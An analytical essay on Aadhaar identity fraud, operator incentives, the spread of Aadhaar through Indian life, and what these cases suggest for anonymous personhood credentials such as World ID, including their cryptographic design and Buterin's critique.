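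In August 2025, police in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh arrested eight people accused of obtaining Aadhaar cards for Rohingya, Bangladeshi and Nepalese people who had no Indian documents. Police said the gang operated in at least nine states and charged Rs 2,000 to Rs 40,000 a card, according to NDTV's *8 Arrested In UP For Making Fake Aadhaar Cards For Rohingyas, Bangladeshis*. The gang allegedly forged birth certificates and proofs of residence, then enrolled its customers using authorised operators' logins.

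ThePrint's *UP ATS nabs kingpin of fake document racket from West Bengal* (2026) reports that the same force arrested an alleged mastermind in July 2026, after 17 earlier arrests. The racket seems to be the same one, although police had said in 2025 that they already had the mastermind. Neither report gives the number of cards the gang obtained.

UIDAI had already restricted adult enrolment by March 2023. Only certain centres could enrol adults, and state governments checked every new adult application, according to the Press Information Bureau's *UIDAI's relentless initiatives lead to strengthening of Aadhaar eco-system* (2023). Police say the gang avoided these restrictions by using certificates that showed adults as under 18.

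By July 2025, UIDAI was also sending most foreign applicants' passport and visa details to the immigration bureau before issuing a number, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Issue of Aadhaar Cards to Unauthorised Foreign Nationals* (2025). But that check covers only people who apply as foreigners, and the gang's customers allegedly applied with Indian documents.

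Most of these customers were presumably real people who wanted one number each. This kind of fraud would do little harm to a personhood issuer that did not care about nationality. But an issuer that relied on birth certificates and took no biometrics would count every convincing forgery as another person.

Many older enrolments are hard to recheck. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that UIDAI did not know how many Aadhaar numbers lacked their supporting documents, which it had stored centrally only since July 2016. In 2017, an anonymous sender gave Supreme Court judges papers alleging that documents were missing for about 450 million of 1.15 billion enrolments. The Wire reviewed the papers, but nobody has confirmed the figure.

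### How pay per enrolment shapes operators' incentives

UIDAI pays the registrar, usually a government department or bank, for each enrolment that produces an Aadhaar number. Registrars can pass part of this to a contractor, which passes part of its share to the operator. The government told the Lok Sabha that the rate was Rs 50 at first and Rs 40 from April 2012. A memorandum from UIDAI (2025) raised it to Rs 125 for enrolling anyone over five, but left it at Rs 50 for registrars that have not brought enrolment in-house.

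Operators earn money only when an enrolment succeeds, which discourages mistakes that UIDAI is likely to catch. But it also gives them a reason to accept doubtful papers, because they earn nothing if they turn the applicant away.

Operators also had costs to recover. *How trustworthy are the entries in the Aadhaar Database?* (Venkatanarayanan, 2017) puts the cost of an operator's equipment in 2012 at Rs 130,000 to 140,000. Even an operator who kept the whole Rs 40 would have needed 3,250 enrolments to earn back Rs 130,000. The paper also cites a press report of operators charging Rs 5,000 for a forged enrolment, 100 times the Rs 50 that UIDAI paid for a genuine one.

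Suppose an operator can take a bribe b, the chance of getting caught is q, the fine is F, and the other costs of getting caught, such as losing the job, are worth L. Cheating pays if

b > q(F + L).

In 2012, the government announced a fine of ten times the enrolment payment, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Enrolment for Unique Identity Cards* (2012). That came to Rs 400 at the time. Even if UIDAI had caught every case, the fine would not have deterred anyone from taking a Rs 5,000 bribe, so deterrence depended on L. The fine also fell on the registrar, so the operator might not have paid it.

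Fines are now much higher for some offences. Under its new penalty policy, UIDAI (2025) can fine a registrar Rs 25,000 if an operator takes a picture of a photograph instead of the applicant, and Rs 10,000 for a tampered government document. But "photoshop" documents carry a fine of Rs 50, and UIDAI suspends the operator only at the thirtieth such error in a month.

The policy also caps fines for faults found in quality checks at 10% of what UIDAI owes the registrar for the period. If UIDAI owes a registrar Rs 1 million, the fines for four photographs of photographs reach the cap, and the registrar pays nothing more for further faults found in quality checks that period. Fines for violations that UIDAI discovers through inspections, surveys or investigations have no cap.

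### Corrupt operators and stolen logins

By December 2017, UIDAI had suspended about 50,000 operators, according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Blacklisting of Aadhaar Operators* (2017). UIDAI blacklisted operators mainly for making too many errors, so this figure does not measure fraud. Business Standard's *Close to 12,000 Aadhaar enrolment operators suspended in recent months* reports that UIDAI blacklisted 7,000 in a single February for failing to verify just one document. The head of an operators' association complained that they never learned why. The Press Information Bureau's 2023 release gives a more useful figure, reporting that UIDAI had suspended about 1.2% of operators in the previous year for attempted fraud.

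UIDAI had cancelled hundreds of thousands of duplicate Aadhaar numbers by 2019. Its Bengaluru office had also received reports of different residents holding numbers based on the same biometric data, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India. The minister's 2017 statement to parliament that UIDAI rejected all the faulty enrolments before they became Aadhaar numbers can therefore be true only of the faults UIDAI noticed in time.

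In September 2017, police in Uttar Pradesh arrested ten people after UIDAI complained that they were misusing operators' logins, according to Outlook India's *10 Arrested In UP Over Misuse Of Aadhaar Operator Credentials*. Operators originally logged in with a fingerprint. Police told The Hindu that UIDAI added an iris check after fraudsters began copying those fingerprints, and investigators feared that hackers had altered the enrolment software to bypass the iris check. According to NDTV, the alleged mastermind told police he was an assistant manager at a private firm authorised by UIDAI.

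It is unclear whether the group created any false identities. Venkatanarayanan argues that it did, and that operators may have been able to bypass the iris check for about a year before UIDAI fixed the flaw in May 2017. UIDAI (2018) denied that anyone could create Aadhaar numbers this way, saying it rejected such enrolments.

The payment rule gives Venkatanarayanan some support, since few people would have bought software that never produced a paid enrolment. But buyers could also have used the software to enrol real people at unauthorised centres. So the evidence that outsiders got into the enrolment system is much stronger than the evidence that they filled the database with invented people.

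UIDAI responded by moving enrolment to government premises, banks and post offices. The government told the Lok Sabha that it had also received reports of corruption among operators at Common Service Centres, a network of local shops offering government services. UIDAI later restricted where each enrolment machine could operate and how many people it could enrol in a day. In 2023 it said its software could detect artificial fingers and enrolments that mixed several people's biometrics.

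These measures did not end the misuse of logins. HuffPost India (2018) describes two unauthorised centres near Delhi that used rubber stamps of authorised operators' thumbprints. The operators were relatives of the people running the centres. Seven years later, the Uttar Pradesh gang allegedly had authorised users' thumbprints and iris images.

### Changing someone's record

Because nearly all adults are enrolled, a fraudster can often gain more by changing an existing record than by creating a new one. In November 2026, Mumbai police sent two people to service centres to change their addresses without supporting documents. Kharade's *Mumbai Police Bust Alleged Aadhaar Address Update Racket In Govandi* reports that both paid and were notified that their updates had gone through. Police say one suspect admitted to editing an electricity bill. The officers had chosen centres they already suspected,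 so the two successes do not show how common the practice is.

Changing a phone number is more dangerous than changing an address, because UIDAI sends one-time passwords to the registered phone. In April 2026, a businessman in Ahmedabad, Gujarat, complained that someone had changed his registered number without his permission. Police arrested four people that month, according to Gujarat Samachar's *Ahmedabad cyber police bust deepfake-enabled Aadhaar fraud racket, four arrested* (2026). They arrested three more in May.

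Police allege that a group collected victims' photographs and personal data online and used AI tools to turn the photographs into videos of blinking faces. The group then used official update equipment at service centres to change the registered phone numbers, according to DeshGujarat's *AI Deepfake Aadhaar Scam Exposed in Ahmedabad; Four Accused Nabbed* (2026). The videos allegedly passed the equipment's face check, and the victims never received a one-time password.

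Once the group controlled a victim's phone number, it could access the victim's DigiLocker, the government's online document store. It then allegedly opened bank accounts and applied for loans. Asianet Newsable's *Ahmedabad* (2026) reports a loan of Rs 25,000 in the complainant's name.

These remain police allegations, and neither NDTV nor Gujarat Samachar's *Cyber Cell busts AI-driven deepfake loan fraud racket, three more masterminds arrested* (2026) reports a response from UIDAI. It is unclear how much the fraud depended on a weakness in the face check, because police say the group had access to official equipment as well as convincing videos.

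Still, the case is a serious warning about liveness checks. If the police are right, a fake video passed a blink test much like the one that Ghisi Devi, the bedridden pensioner in Rajasthan, had repeatedly failed.

The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre warned in June 2026 that deepfakes could defeat face checks, liveness tests, video identity checks and account recovery. The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026) reports that fraudsters may record a victim's facial movements during a video call, and that the centre urged banks to adopt tools for detecting synthetic video. IANS's *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (2026) reports that the advisory said it did not imply a weakness in any particular service.

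The advisory called locking one's biometrics "the strongest defence" against this kind of remote identity theft. Nobody can authenticate with locked biometrics until the holder unlocks them. This suits someone who rarely uses biometrics, but a widow who collects rations with her fingerprint would have to unlock hers every month.

### Fraud at the moment of use

A thief can pass the fingerprint check with his own fingerprints if his Aadhaar number is falsely linked to someone else's account. Venkatanarayanan describes a student accused of linking his number to a college savings account and using his fingerprints to withdraw Rs 1.1 million. Investigators could trace him by those fingerprints, but if a thief used a copy of someone else's fingerprint, the record would point to the victim.

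UIDAI's main defence against copied fingerprints is a liveness check. In February 2023, the Press Information Bureau (2023) announced that UIDAI had introduced a machine-learning system for fingerprint authentication. UIDAI's *Annual Report 2022-23* says that the system uses both the finger's ridge pattern and an image of the finger, and that UIDAI was upgrading its authentication devices.

The March 2023 press release does not say how many fake fingerprints the check had caught or how many real ones it had rejected. Aadhaar handled 1.36 billion fingerprint authentications in January 2023, so a stricter check that wrongly rejected even one real finger in a thousand would add about 1.4 million failures a month.

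### Has anyone breached the central database?

In December 2025, the government told parliament that Aadhaar holders' data had never been breached from UIDAI's database, according to *Govt says no breach of Aadhaar card holders' data* (News On AIR, 2025). *No data breach, Aadhaar transfer saved Rs 50,000 cr* (Makkar, 2017) reports that UIDAI had gone further in March 2017, saying that in seven years it had found no case of biometric misuse that led to identity theft and financial loss.

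The government's claim about the database may be true, but outsiders have had little chance to test it. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India noted that UIDAI had an international security certification, but that auditors could not see its information security files.

Personal data has leaked or been misused elsewhere in the system. In 2017, Venkatanarayanan cited reports of leaks involving a government hospital system and the phone company Reliance Jio. That August, Bengaluru police arrested a man accused of using an app to illegally obtain Aadhaar data through UIDAI's server, according to Scroll.in's *Gang of 10 arrested for making fake Aadhaar cards in Kanpur*. This might not count as a breach of the central database if the app used an existing route for identity checks, but it would still have exposed people's data.

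UIDAI knows little about how well its partners protect data. The auditors found that it had approved organisations to send authentication requests without first inspecting their infrastructure, and could not confirm that they followed its security rules. Banks will soon have more to protect. Free Press Journal's *UIDAI Launches New Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK* reports that a new UIDAI tool lets them run face checks on their own servers.

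A secure central database would not have prevented the frauds described here, because none of them required stealing biometric data from it. In Ahmedabad, the group allegedly found personal data outside Aadhaar, then changed the victims' Aadhaar records through an official channel.

### What a personhood issuer would share

Any issuer that enrols people in person would have to trust its staff, because cryptography can prove that a credential is genuine but not that the operator who approved it was honest. If the issuer paid a fee for each new user, its operators would have much the same incentives as UIDAI's.

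Fraud could also be harder to clean up if an issuer kept no link between applicants and credentials. UIDAI can trace an enrolment to an operator and cancel the number, but such an issuer might have to cancel every credential a corrupt operator had approved, including those held by honest people.

Account recovery is the closest parallel to the Ahmedabad case. Changing the phone number on an Aadhaar record and replacing a lost personhood credential both give control to whoever passes the recovery check. If a thief took over a credential, the issuer would still have one credential for one real person, but the wrong person would be using it, and the victim might struggle to prove that an anonymous credential was theirs. A broker who took over thousands of credentials, or bought them from willing holders, could control many accounts without enrolling any false identities.

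Remote checks weaken the idea behind personhood credentials. In 2024, Adler and colleagues chose physical presence as one of two things that AI could not fake, but a video face check tests only how someone appears on a screen. Requiring people to recover a credential in person would make deepfakes much less useful, but it would also bring back the distant offices and repeat trips that keep people from getting Aadhaar.

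UIDAI is making more of its services remote. Its app already lets holders change their phone number and address without going in person, according to IANS. This helps people who live far from a centre, but it makes the security of the remote check more important.

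## How did Aadhaar spread through daily life, and would an anonymous credential do the same?

An Aadhaar number becomes more useful to a thief each time another bank or office accepts it. The government first approved a unique ID only for poor families, so its use for bank accounts and loans looks like function creep, the spread of a system beyond its original purpose.

That description is only partly right. Nadhamuni's early slides already listed banking as a use, and the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026) calls Aadhaar a "purpose-agnostic" platform. UIDAI built a general-purpose ID from the start, but governments justified it to the public, and later to the courts, mainly as a way to deliver welfare.

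### From six programmes to more than 3,000 schemes

When UIDAI began issuing numbers in 2010, enrolment was voluntary. Some public bodies soon insisted on a number, and in September 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for lacking one. In August 2015 the court restricted Aadhaar to food rations and cooking fuel subsidies. That October it added public works, pensions for the poor, basic bank accounts and the employees' provident fund, and required that use remain voluntary in all six programmes.

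In March 2016 Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act, and Section 7 gave the government legal power to require Aadhaar for subsidies, benefits and services paid for from central funds. In 2017 the government extended the requirement to people who received no welfare. From July, taxpayers had to quote their Aadhaar number on their returns. Banks had to suspend accounts that customers had not linked by the end of the year, and phone companies had to re-verify every subscriber. The bank and phone deadlines moved several times while the Supreme Court heard a challenge to the whole system.

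The court ruled in September 2018, by four judges to one.

| Use | Before the judgment | What the court did | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefits | Compulsory under the 2016 Act | Upheld it | Still compulsory, though the law promises alternatives |
| Income tax | Compulsory from July 2017 | Upheld it | Still compulsory |
| Bank accounts | Customers had to link their accounts | Struck it down | A voluntary option since 2019 |
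| Mobile phones | Companies had to re-verify every subscriber | Struck it down | A voluntary option since 2019 |
| Private companies | Allowed under a contract | Struck it down | Allowed with government approval, for more purposes since 2025 |

The majority accepted that the state could require an ID to protect welfare spending. It found the bank and phone rules disproportionate because they treated every resident as a possible criminal. It also struck down the part of Section 57 that let companies use Aadhaar under a private contract. The court called the section "susceptible to misuse", according to The Hitavada's *Government amends Aadhaar Act* (2025).

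Justice D.Y. Chandrachud dissented and would have struck down the entire Act. He objected that the government had passed it as a money bill, a procedure that deprives the upper house of its veto. He also thought Section 7 was far too broad, because "benefits" and "services" could cover almost any dealing with the state. He wrote that if the government required Aadhaar for every such dealing, nobody could live in contemporary India without it.

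The limits on private use began to loosen within six months. A March 2019 ordinance, which Parliament made law that July, removed Section 57 but let banks and phone companies offer Aadhaar as one way for customers to identify themselves. It also let the government permit further uses by issuing rules. In August 2022, UIDAI told ministries and states that people claiming subsidies needed an Aadhaar number or a slip showing they had applied for one, according to Business Standard's *Aadhaar number mandatory for availing of govt subsidies and benefits*.

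Companies gained their broadest access to Aadhaar on 31 January 2025, through the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance (Social Welfare, Innovation, Knowledge) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025). The ministry's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) named online shopping, travel, tourism, hospitality and health as services that would benefit. A company must submit a proposal and have it approved, and Mondaq's *Aadhaar authentication for private entities* explains that the company may use Aadhaar only for purposes specified in the rules. The ministry told parliament that UIDAI must also register the company as an authorised user.

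PWOnlyIAS's *Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), a note for civil-service exam candidates, says the new rules go "directly against" the 2018 judgment. That is arguable, because the judges objected to companies relying on a private contract, whereas the new uses rest on a statute and need official approval. But a hotel chain that could not have asked for Aadhaar after the judgment can now apply to do so. Consent is supposed to be voluntary, but a guest who arrives at midnight may not feel able to refuse.

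By March 2026, more than 3,100 benefit schemes and 360 public services used Aadhaar, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT. Comparing this with the six programmes of 2015 exaggerates the growth, because those six were large national programmes and the 3,100 include state schemes. The expansion is still huge, and these figures exclude companies' use of Aadhaar.

The volume of checks has grown less steadily. UIDAI recorded 2.26 billion in February 2023 and 2.21 billion in August 2025. Digital India's *UIDAI records 221 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in August 2025* (2025) presents the later figure, a 10.3% rise over the previous August, as a sign of growing use. The increase was clearer by September 2026, when there were about 100 million checks a day, or 3 billion a month. Volume is also a poor measure of how far Aadhaar has spread. A family may authenticate every month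 for rations but only once to open a bank account, and being refused the account may matter just as much as being refused rations.

### Aadhaar in the electoral-roll revisions

In June 2025 the Election Commission began rebuilding Bihar's electoral roll through a Special Intensive Revision. The commission left Aadhaar off its list of eleven acceptable documents. That September the Supreme Court ordered the commission to accept Aadhaar as a twelfth, as proof of identity but not of citizenship. This time, people defending voters pushed to widen Aadhaar's use, arguing that it was the document voters were most likely to have.

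Accepting Aadhaar did not settle who belonged on the electoral roll. *Yes SIR, no voters* (Anand) reports that Bihar's rolls lost 4.7 million voters between June and September 2025. The Election Commission extended the roll revision to other states, and the Supreme Court upheld it in May 2026. By July, voters in West Bengal facing exclusion had filed more than 3 million appeals (Hindustan Times, *Deletion from electoral roll doesn’t take away citizenship*, 2026). In October, Abhay Oka, a former Supreme Court judge, called on the court to reconsider its ruling (Benwal, *Supreme Court Must Revisit Verdict Upholding SIR*, 2026). That month, the court asked the commission to respond to a new challenge (Mohanty, *SC issues notice to ECI on SIR, voter deletions*, 2026).

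One kind of spread occurs when officials accept a card as proof of things it was never meant to prove. Roy's *Supreme Court seeks Centre, ECI response on plea* describes a petition asking the court to confine Aadhaar to proof of identity and stop its use as proof of citizenship, domicile, address or date of birth. Any office that relies on Aadhaar for these details inherits the mistakes in the record. A personhood credential would avoid this problem because it contains no address or birth date.

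In the second, a person who loses one record also loses others. The Supreme Court said in August 2026 that removal from the electoral roll does not by itself take away other citizenship rights (Jain, 2026, *Bihar SIR Judgment Clarifies That Electoral Roll Exclusion Won't Result In Loss*). Anonymity would give some protection. A forum that banned someone could not pass the ban to her bank through the credential, because the bank would know her under a different pseudonym. But if the issuer cancelled the credential itself, she would lose access everywhere that required it.

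### Why the next organisation asks for it

Aadhaar could spread to all 3,100 schemes without anyone planning it. Once most people have an ID, each new organisation can gain by requiring it, while most of the harm falls on the people who are turned away.

Suppose a company saves an amount s on each customer who uses the ID and loses a profit l on each one it refuses. If a share u of its customers have no usable ID, requiring one pays when

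(1 − u)s > ul, or u < s / (s + l).

A company with 1,000 customers might save Rs 20 on each customer who has an ID and lose Rs 200 on each one it refuses for not having one. If half the customers lack the ID, making it compulsory would save the company Rs 10,000 and lose it Rs 100,000, so it will not do so. If only 3% lack it, the share of Indian adults without Aadhaar in 2019, the company would save Rs 19,400 and lose Rs 6,000, a net gain of Rs 13,400. But if being refused costs each of those 30 people Rs 1,000, they lose Rs 30,000 in total, which is more than the company gains and does not appear in its accounts.

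A welfare office may have even less reason to hesitate, because refusing someone can save it money. Jharkhand cut the grain it sent out when records showed fewer successful collections. For such an office l is zero or negative, so requiring ID can benefit the office even when many people have none.

Each new requirement also leads more people to enrol, which makes the next one easier to impose. Larkin and DiResta found that uptake was fairly high even where the law did not require an ID, which fits this account. The people still without an ID are increasingly those who cannot easily get one, such as the homeless people Aadhaar's enrolment centres failed to reach.

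Supporters of wide use point to its benefits. The Ministry of Electronics & IT says that Aadhaar makes it easy to get banking, phones, credit and insurance. For a migrant worker with no electricity bill in his name, one number that works for all four is much better than four sets of paperwork. Wide use also spreads the cost of enrolment over many services, and checking a number should cost a bank less than collecting and inspecting photocopies. In the 2019 survey, about half the respondents had used Aadhaar to get a service they had never had before.

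This is a good argument for letting people use Aadhaar widely, but a weaker one for requiring them to. Aadhaar is just as convenient for the migrant worker if his neighbour can still open an account with a passport. The ministry doesn't say how much money was saved, and its claim that Aadhaar has helped make welfare delivery "leak-proof" is hard to reconcile with Jharkhand, where fingerprint checks alone did not measurably reduce leakage.

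### How a holder proves personhood without showing the credential

Adler and colleagues hope to get the benefits of a widely accepted ID without leaving records that anyone can link. The method they sketch uses a hash function, written H, which turns any input into a fixed-length string. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work out the input from the string. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain on which several such systems run, describes a simple version in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025).

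1. The user's phone picks a long random secret, s, and computes H(s).
2. The issuer checks that the user is a real person who has not enrolled before, then adds H(s) to a public list. The phone never sends s to anyone.
3. When the user joins a forum, the phone computes a pseudonym, n = H(s, forum), from the secret and the forum's name.
4. The phone sends n with a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I know a secret s such that H(s) is on the issuer's list and H(s, forum) equals n."
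5. The forum checks the proof and looks for n among its existing accounts. If n is new, the user can open an account.

Without the first half of the statement, a bot could invent secrets and join as often as it liked. The second half stops a real holder from sending a different random string each time and claiming that each is a new pseudonym. Adler and colleagues compare the method to the way digital cash systems stop people from spending the same coin twice.

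A protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr shows how someone can prove that they know a secret without revealing it. The prover publishes y = gˢ, where g is a fixed number and the arithmetic takes place in a system where nobody can feasibly recover s from y. The prover picks a new random number r and sends t = gʳ. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, and the prover answers with z = r + cs. The verifier then checks that

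gᶻ = t × yᶜ.

The two sides are equal because gʳ⁺ᶜˢ is gʳ multiplied by (gˢ)ᶜ. The verifier cannot learn anything about s from z, because the verifier does not know r. Someone who did not know s could prepare one convincing answer by guessing the challenge in advance, but anyone able to answer two different challenges for the same t could calculate s as (z₁ − z₂) / (c₁ − c₂), and so must already know it.

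Schnorr's protocol proves that a user knows the secret behind one visible entry on a list. A personhood credential also has to hide which entry is the user's. Adler and colleagues mention ring signatures, which prove that somebody in a group signed a message without showing who, and more general proofs that work for almost any statement.

The secret s has to be random. If the issuer used each person's Aadhaar number as s, anyone could compute the pseudonym for every possible number and find the one that matched. There are at most a trillion 12-digit numbers, so a computer testing a billion a second would finish in about 17 minutes.

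### When two services compare records

Suppose Meera uses her credential to join a political forum and a counselling website. The strings below are invented and shortened.

| Record | Issuer | Forum | Counselling site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meera's name | Known from enrolment | Unknown | Unknown |
| Value from the credential | 42d0…, somewhere on a long list | 7f3a… | c19e… |
| Phone number | Not kept | Ends in 4417 | Ends in 4417 |
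| What she did | Unknown | Her posts | Her appointments |

If the forum and the counselling site compare pseudonyms, they find no match. The issuer cannot help them, because even if it knew which entry was Meera's, it could not compute 7f3a… from 42d0… without her secret. If both sites had stored her Aadhaar number, they could have matched the accounts with one search.

Both sites also collected Meera's phone number to send login codes, so they can still link her accounts by matching it. Adler and colleagues promise only that nobody can link accounts through the credential itself, and say that companies could go on tracking users through their browsers. They suggest that credentials might make tracking somewhat harder if websites stopped asking for phone numbers and email addresses.

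Her writing style can also identify her. Buterin points out that 33 bits are enough to single out one person in the world, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Word choice, topics and posting times each supply a few bits, and AI tools make it easier to combine them. He has published anonymously by writing in another language and having an AI model on his own computer translate the text into English.

### What happens when someone demands the secret

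Buterin's main objection is that people with power over the holder could force her to reveal all her accounts. If a government makes Meera hand over s, it can compute H(s, name) for every service it knows and find her accounts there. Today she could disclose one account and leave out another, but with s the government could check whether she had left any out. Buterin notes that the United States already requires some visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that employers could make disclosure a condition of a job.

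He describes a partial defence in which the service and the user compute the pseudonym together, so that the user cannot prove which account is theirs without the service's help. This makes coercion harder, but the service has to stay online and cooperate. The defence also gives little protection against a government that can pressure both the service and the user.

He also objects that the limit on accounts could leave people with less privacy than they have now. An ordinary person can easily open about five Google accounts and use one for work, one for family and one for things they want to keep private from both. If services allowed only one account per credential, people could no longer separate their activities this way, even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

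The cryptography does not require limiting each person to one account. Adler and colleagues point out that a website could allow each holder three verified accounts that nobody could link. Buterin explains that World ID can generate different pseudonyms for different sessions on the same service. But he expects services to choose what suits their business, and one account per person makes moderation and advertising easier. The loss of second accounts therefore seems likely. It is avoidable, though, because a limit of three would hinder someone running thousands of bots almost as well as a limit of one.

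Buterin thinks even a limit of five accounts per person is risky if everyone knows about it. An employer who had seen four accounts would know to ask for the fifth. With no fixed number, nobody could be sure that a person had revealed every account.

### Buterin's alternative

Buterin would make each extra identity harder to get than the last, rather than set a fixed limit. He reasons that where money buys influence, someone with ten times the resources gets ten times the votes and also has ten times as much to gain from the outcome, so their influence is worth 100 times as much to them. If power grows with the square of the number of identities, the cost should too, so N identities should cost N².

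The first identity would then cost one unit and the fifth would cost nine, for a total of 25 units for all five. Someone who wanted 10,000 identities would pay 100 million units. A flat fee does much less to stop large operations. At the $8 a month that Twitter charged for a checkmark, 10,000 accounts would cost $80,000 a month, which a well-funded influence campaign could afford.

Nobody can charge exactly N², because an issuer would first have to know which identities belonged to the same person. Buterin's practical substitute is "pluralistic identity", in which services accept several kinds of ID and none dominates. Most people can easily get a few, but each further one takes more effort. Someone whose eyes cannot be scanned may have a passport, and a stateless person may know people who can vouch for them. Buterin warns that these advantages disappear if one ID nears a 100% share, because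 a service can then demand that ID alone.

Buterin thinks the risks are much the same whether an ID comes from an eye scan or a passport, since most of them follow from the rule of one ID per person. His essay's argument is therefore broader than a criticism of World, although Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks* presents it partly as one.

Published replies have mostly agreed with him. In *ZK Won't Save Us*, McMullen argues that digital identity must stay plural, but she heads the identity company Billions.Network and so has a commercial interest in the question. IPTF's *Resilient plural identity* describes a person who uses one identity to vote in an online organisation, another for financial transactions and a third to post under a pseudonym, each based on a different source. IPTF is a privacy task force at the Ethereum Foundation, so it was also inclined to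 agree.

Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, but one of their suggestions would weaken that safeguard. They propose that issuers relying on the same state ID card could privately check whether someone had already used it with another issuer. This would stop people from collecting multiple credentials, but it would also make the issuers function almost like a single issuer.

Aadhaar shows how that can happen gradually. Indians still have tax cards, ration cards and phone numbers, but successive rules have tied both cards to Aadhaar, and many phone companies use it to identify customers. Someone with all of these may appear to have several independent forms of ID, but an error in the Aadhaar record can affect the others. To judge whether a system is plural, one would therefore have to ask how many issuers it has and how many of them would still accept a person who had lost their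 government ID.

It is also unclear why services would choose to keep accepting several kinds of ID. Buterin says they do so because they must to reach their users. If 97% of users had the same credential, that reason would largely disappear, and the company in the earlier example would find it profitable to refuse the other 3%.

### Would anonymity slow the spread or speed it up?

Anonymity would slow a credential's spread among organisations that want to know who they are dealing with. A bank uses Aadhaar partly because it returns a name and address, and a tax office has no use for a pseudonym it cannot connect to income. An advertising company would also gain less from a credential that it could not use to combine records. Personhood credentials would therefore probably not replace identity checks in banking and tax, though a bank could still use them to block bots from its website.

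Distrust could also slow the spread of an anonymous credential. Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 people in the United States and Europe for a study also titled *Personhood Credentials*. After an explanatory video, every participant correctly identified the credentials' purpose, but several still doubted that the credentials would be anonymous. One wondered how much an employer would learn from hers. Another said she would stay with email because she knew what information the company kept. Participants generally trusted governments most as issuers, but one refused to use a government credential for social media because she saw it as another layer of surveillance.

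The sample was small, and 87% of participants had a degree, so the results are a poor guide to how a ration customer would react. They are also weak evidence about behaviour, since many people who disliked Aadhaar enrolled anyway because they needed a pension or a phone. One participant had a personal reason to want credentials, as she earned money from online surveys and believed that bots were taking her places.

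The arguments for a faster spread seem stronger, at least for websites that worry about bots. An organisation that asks for a passport has to protect the data and follow the rules that govern it. IPTF lists these obligations as a reason services find strong forms of ID expensive to accept. A credential that reveals nothing removes most of that cost, which raises the saving s in the formula, and it gives customers less reason to object, so fewer of them walk away.

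An anonymous credential could also remove a legal obstacle to compulsory use. India's Supreme Court struck down compulsory Aadhaar links to bank accounts and phones largely because they intruded on everyone's privacy, but it upheld compulsory Aadhaar for welfare despite evidence that the checks excluded people. If privacy is the objection most likely to succeed in court, a requirement that barely affects privacy will be harder to challenge, even if it excludes just as many people.

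Voluntary use can then become compulsory in practice. Imagine a forum with 900 real users and 100 bots, all unverified, so that a tenth of the unverified accounts are fake. If 800 of the real users get a credential, the unverified group shrinks to 100 people and 100 bots. Half of the unverified accounts are now fake, so the forum has a much better reason to block them all. Adler and colleagues describe the same effect for AI agents, citing an economic result called "unraveling". When trustworthy parties can easily prove it, others start to assume the worst about those who don't. They also warn that readers may dismiss what unverified people write as disinformation.

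Demand is already coming from businesses that have little in common except that fake users can harm them. According to anderl100's *One Human, Once*, the dating app Tinder, the video-call service Zoom and the document-signing company Docusign announced partnerships with World on the same day in April 2026.

If anonymous credentials spread this way, it will be hard to see whom they exclude. The Ministry of Electronics & IT says that UIDAI does not record the purpose of each authentication, which protects holders but leaves UIDAI unable to say which uses exclude the most people. An issuer of personhood credentials would know even less, since by design it would not learn when or where anyone used one. A website's operator could count failed attempts but could not tell how many came from bots and how many from people like Ghisi Devi. The count would also miss anyone who had no credential and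 left without trying.

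## What has World ID shown about issuing proof of personhood?

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest working attempt at an anonymous personhood credential. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it, and it launched in 2023. The company Tools for Humanity builds the technology, and a nonprofit, the World Foundation, looks after the protocol. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reports that World had verified more than 18 million people by July 2026. No government required them to enrol, so World has had to give people another reason to sign up.

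### From an iris scan to a credential

To get a World ID, a person downloads an app and visits an Orb, a scanner about the size of a football. The Orb checks that a living human is in front of it and photographs their irises and face. It turns the iris images into an iris code, a string of bits that describes the pattern. As Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* explains, two scans of the same eye can differ because of lighting or angle. The system therefore treats two codes as one person's if they disagree on a low enough share of bits. If no earlier code is that close, the person gets a credential, which stays on their phone.

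World ID's check for repeat enrollments serves the same purpose as UIDAI's de-duplication, but it uses only irises and no name. It also needs a lasting record of everyone who has enrolled, and World has moved that record several times.

| Period | Photographs | Iris codes |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | Deleted, unless the user agreed to storage | On a server run by Tools for Humanity |
| From early 2024 | On the user's phone | On the same server |
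| From May 2024 | On the user's phone | Split into secret shares |
| From 2025 | On the user's phone | Split among outside organisations |

The Conversation describes the original choice between "With Data Storage" and "Without Data Storage". People who declined storage might have to visit an Orb again later. WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, a copy of an older white paper, confirms that Tools for Humanity ran the server that compared the codes. Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024) announced the end of optional central storage. That May, the Worldcoin Foundation said it had moved the codes into a system of secret shares and deleted the old codes.

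Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing separately. To hide the number 7, a computer could pick two random numbers, say 41 and −12, and calculate a third, −22, so that all three add up to 7. It then gives each piece to a different organisation. If it splits a second number the same way, each organisation can add its two pieces, and the three results will add up to the sum of the hidden numbers. To multiply hidden numbers, the organisations also have to exchange some messages. With both operations, they can count how many bits differ between two iris codes without any of them seeing either code.

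Since 2025, the engineering company Nethermind has worked with the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a centre at the University of California, Berkeley to store the data and run the comparisons. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, neither the World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs any of the computers involved.

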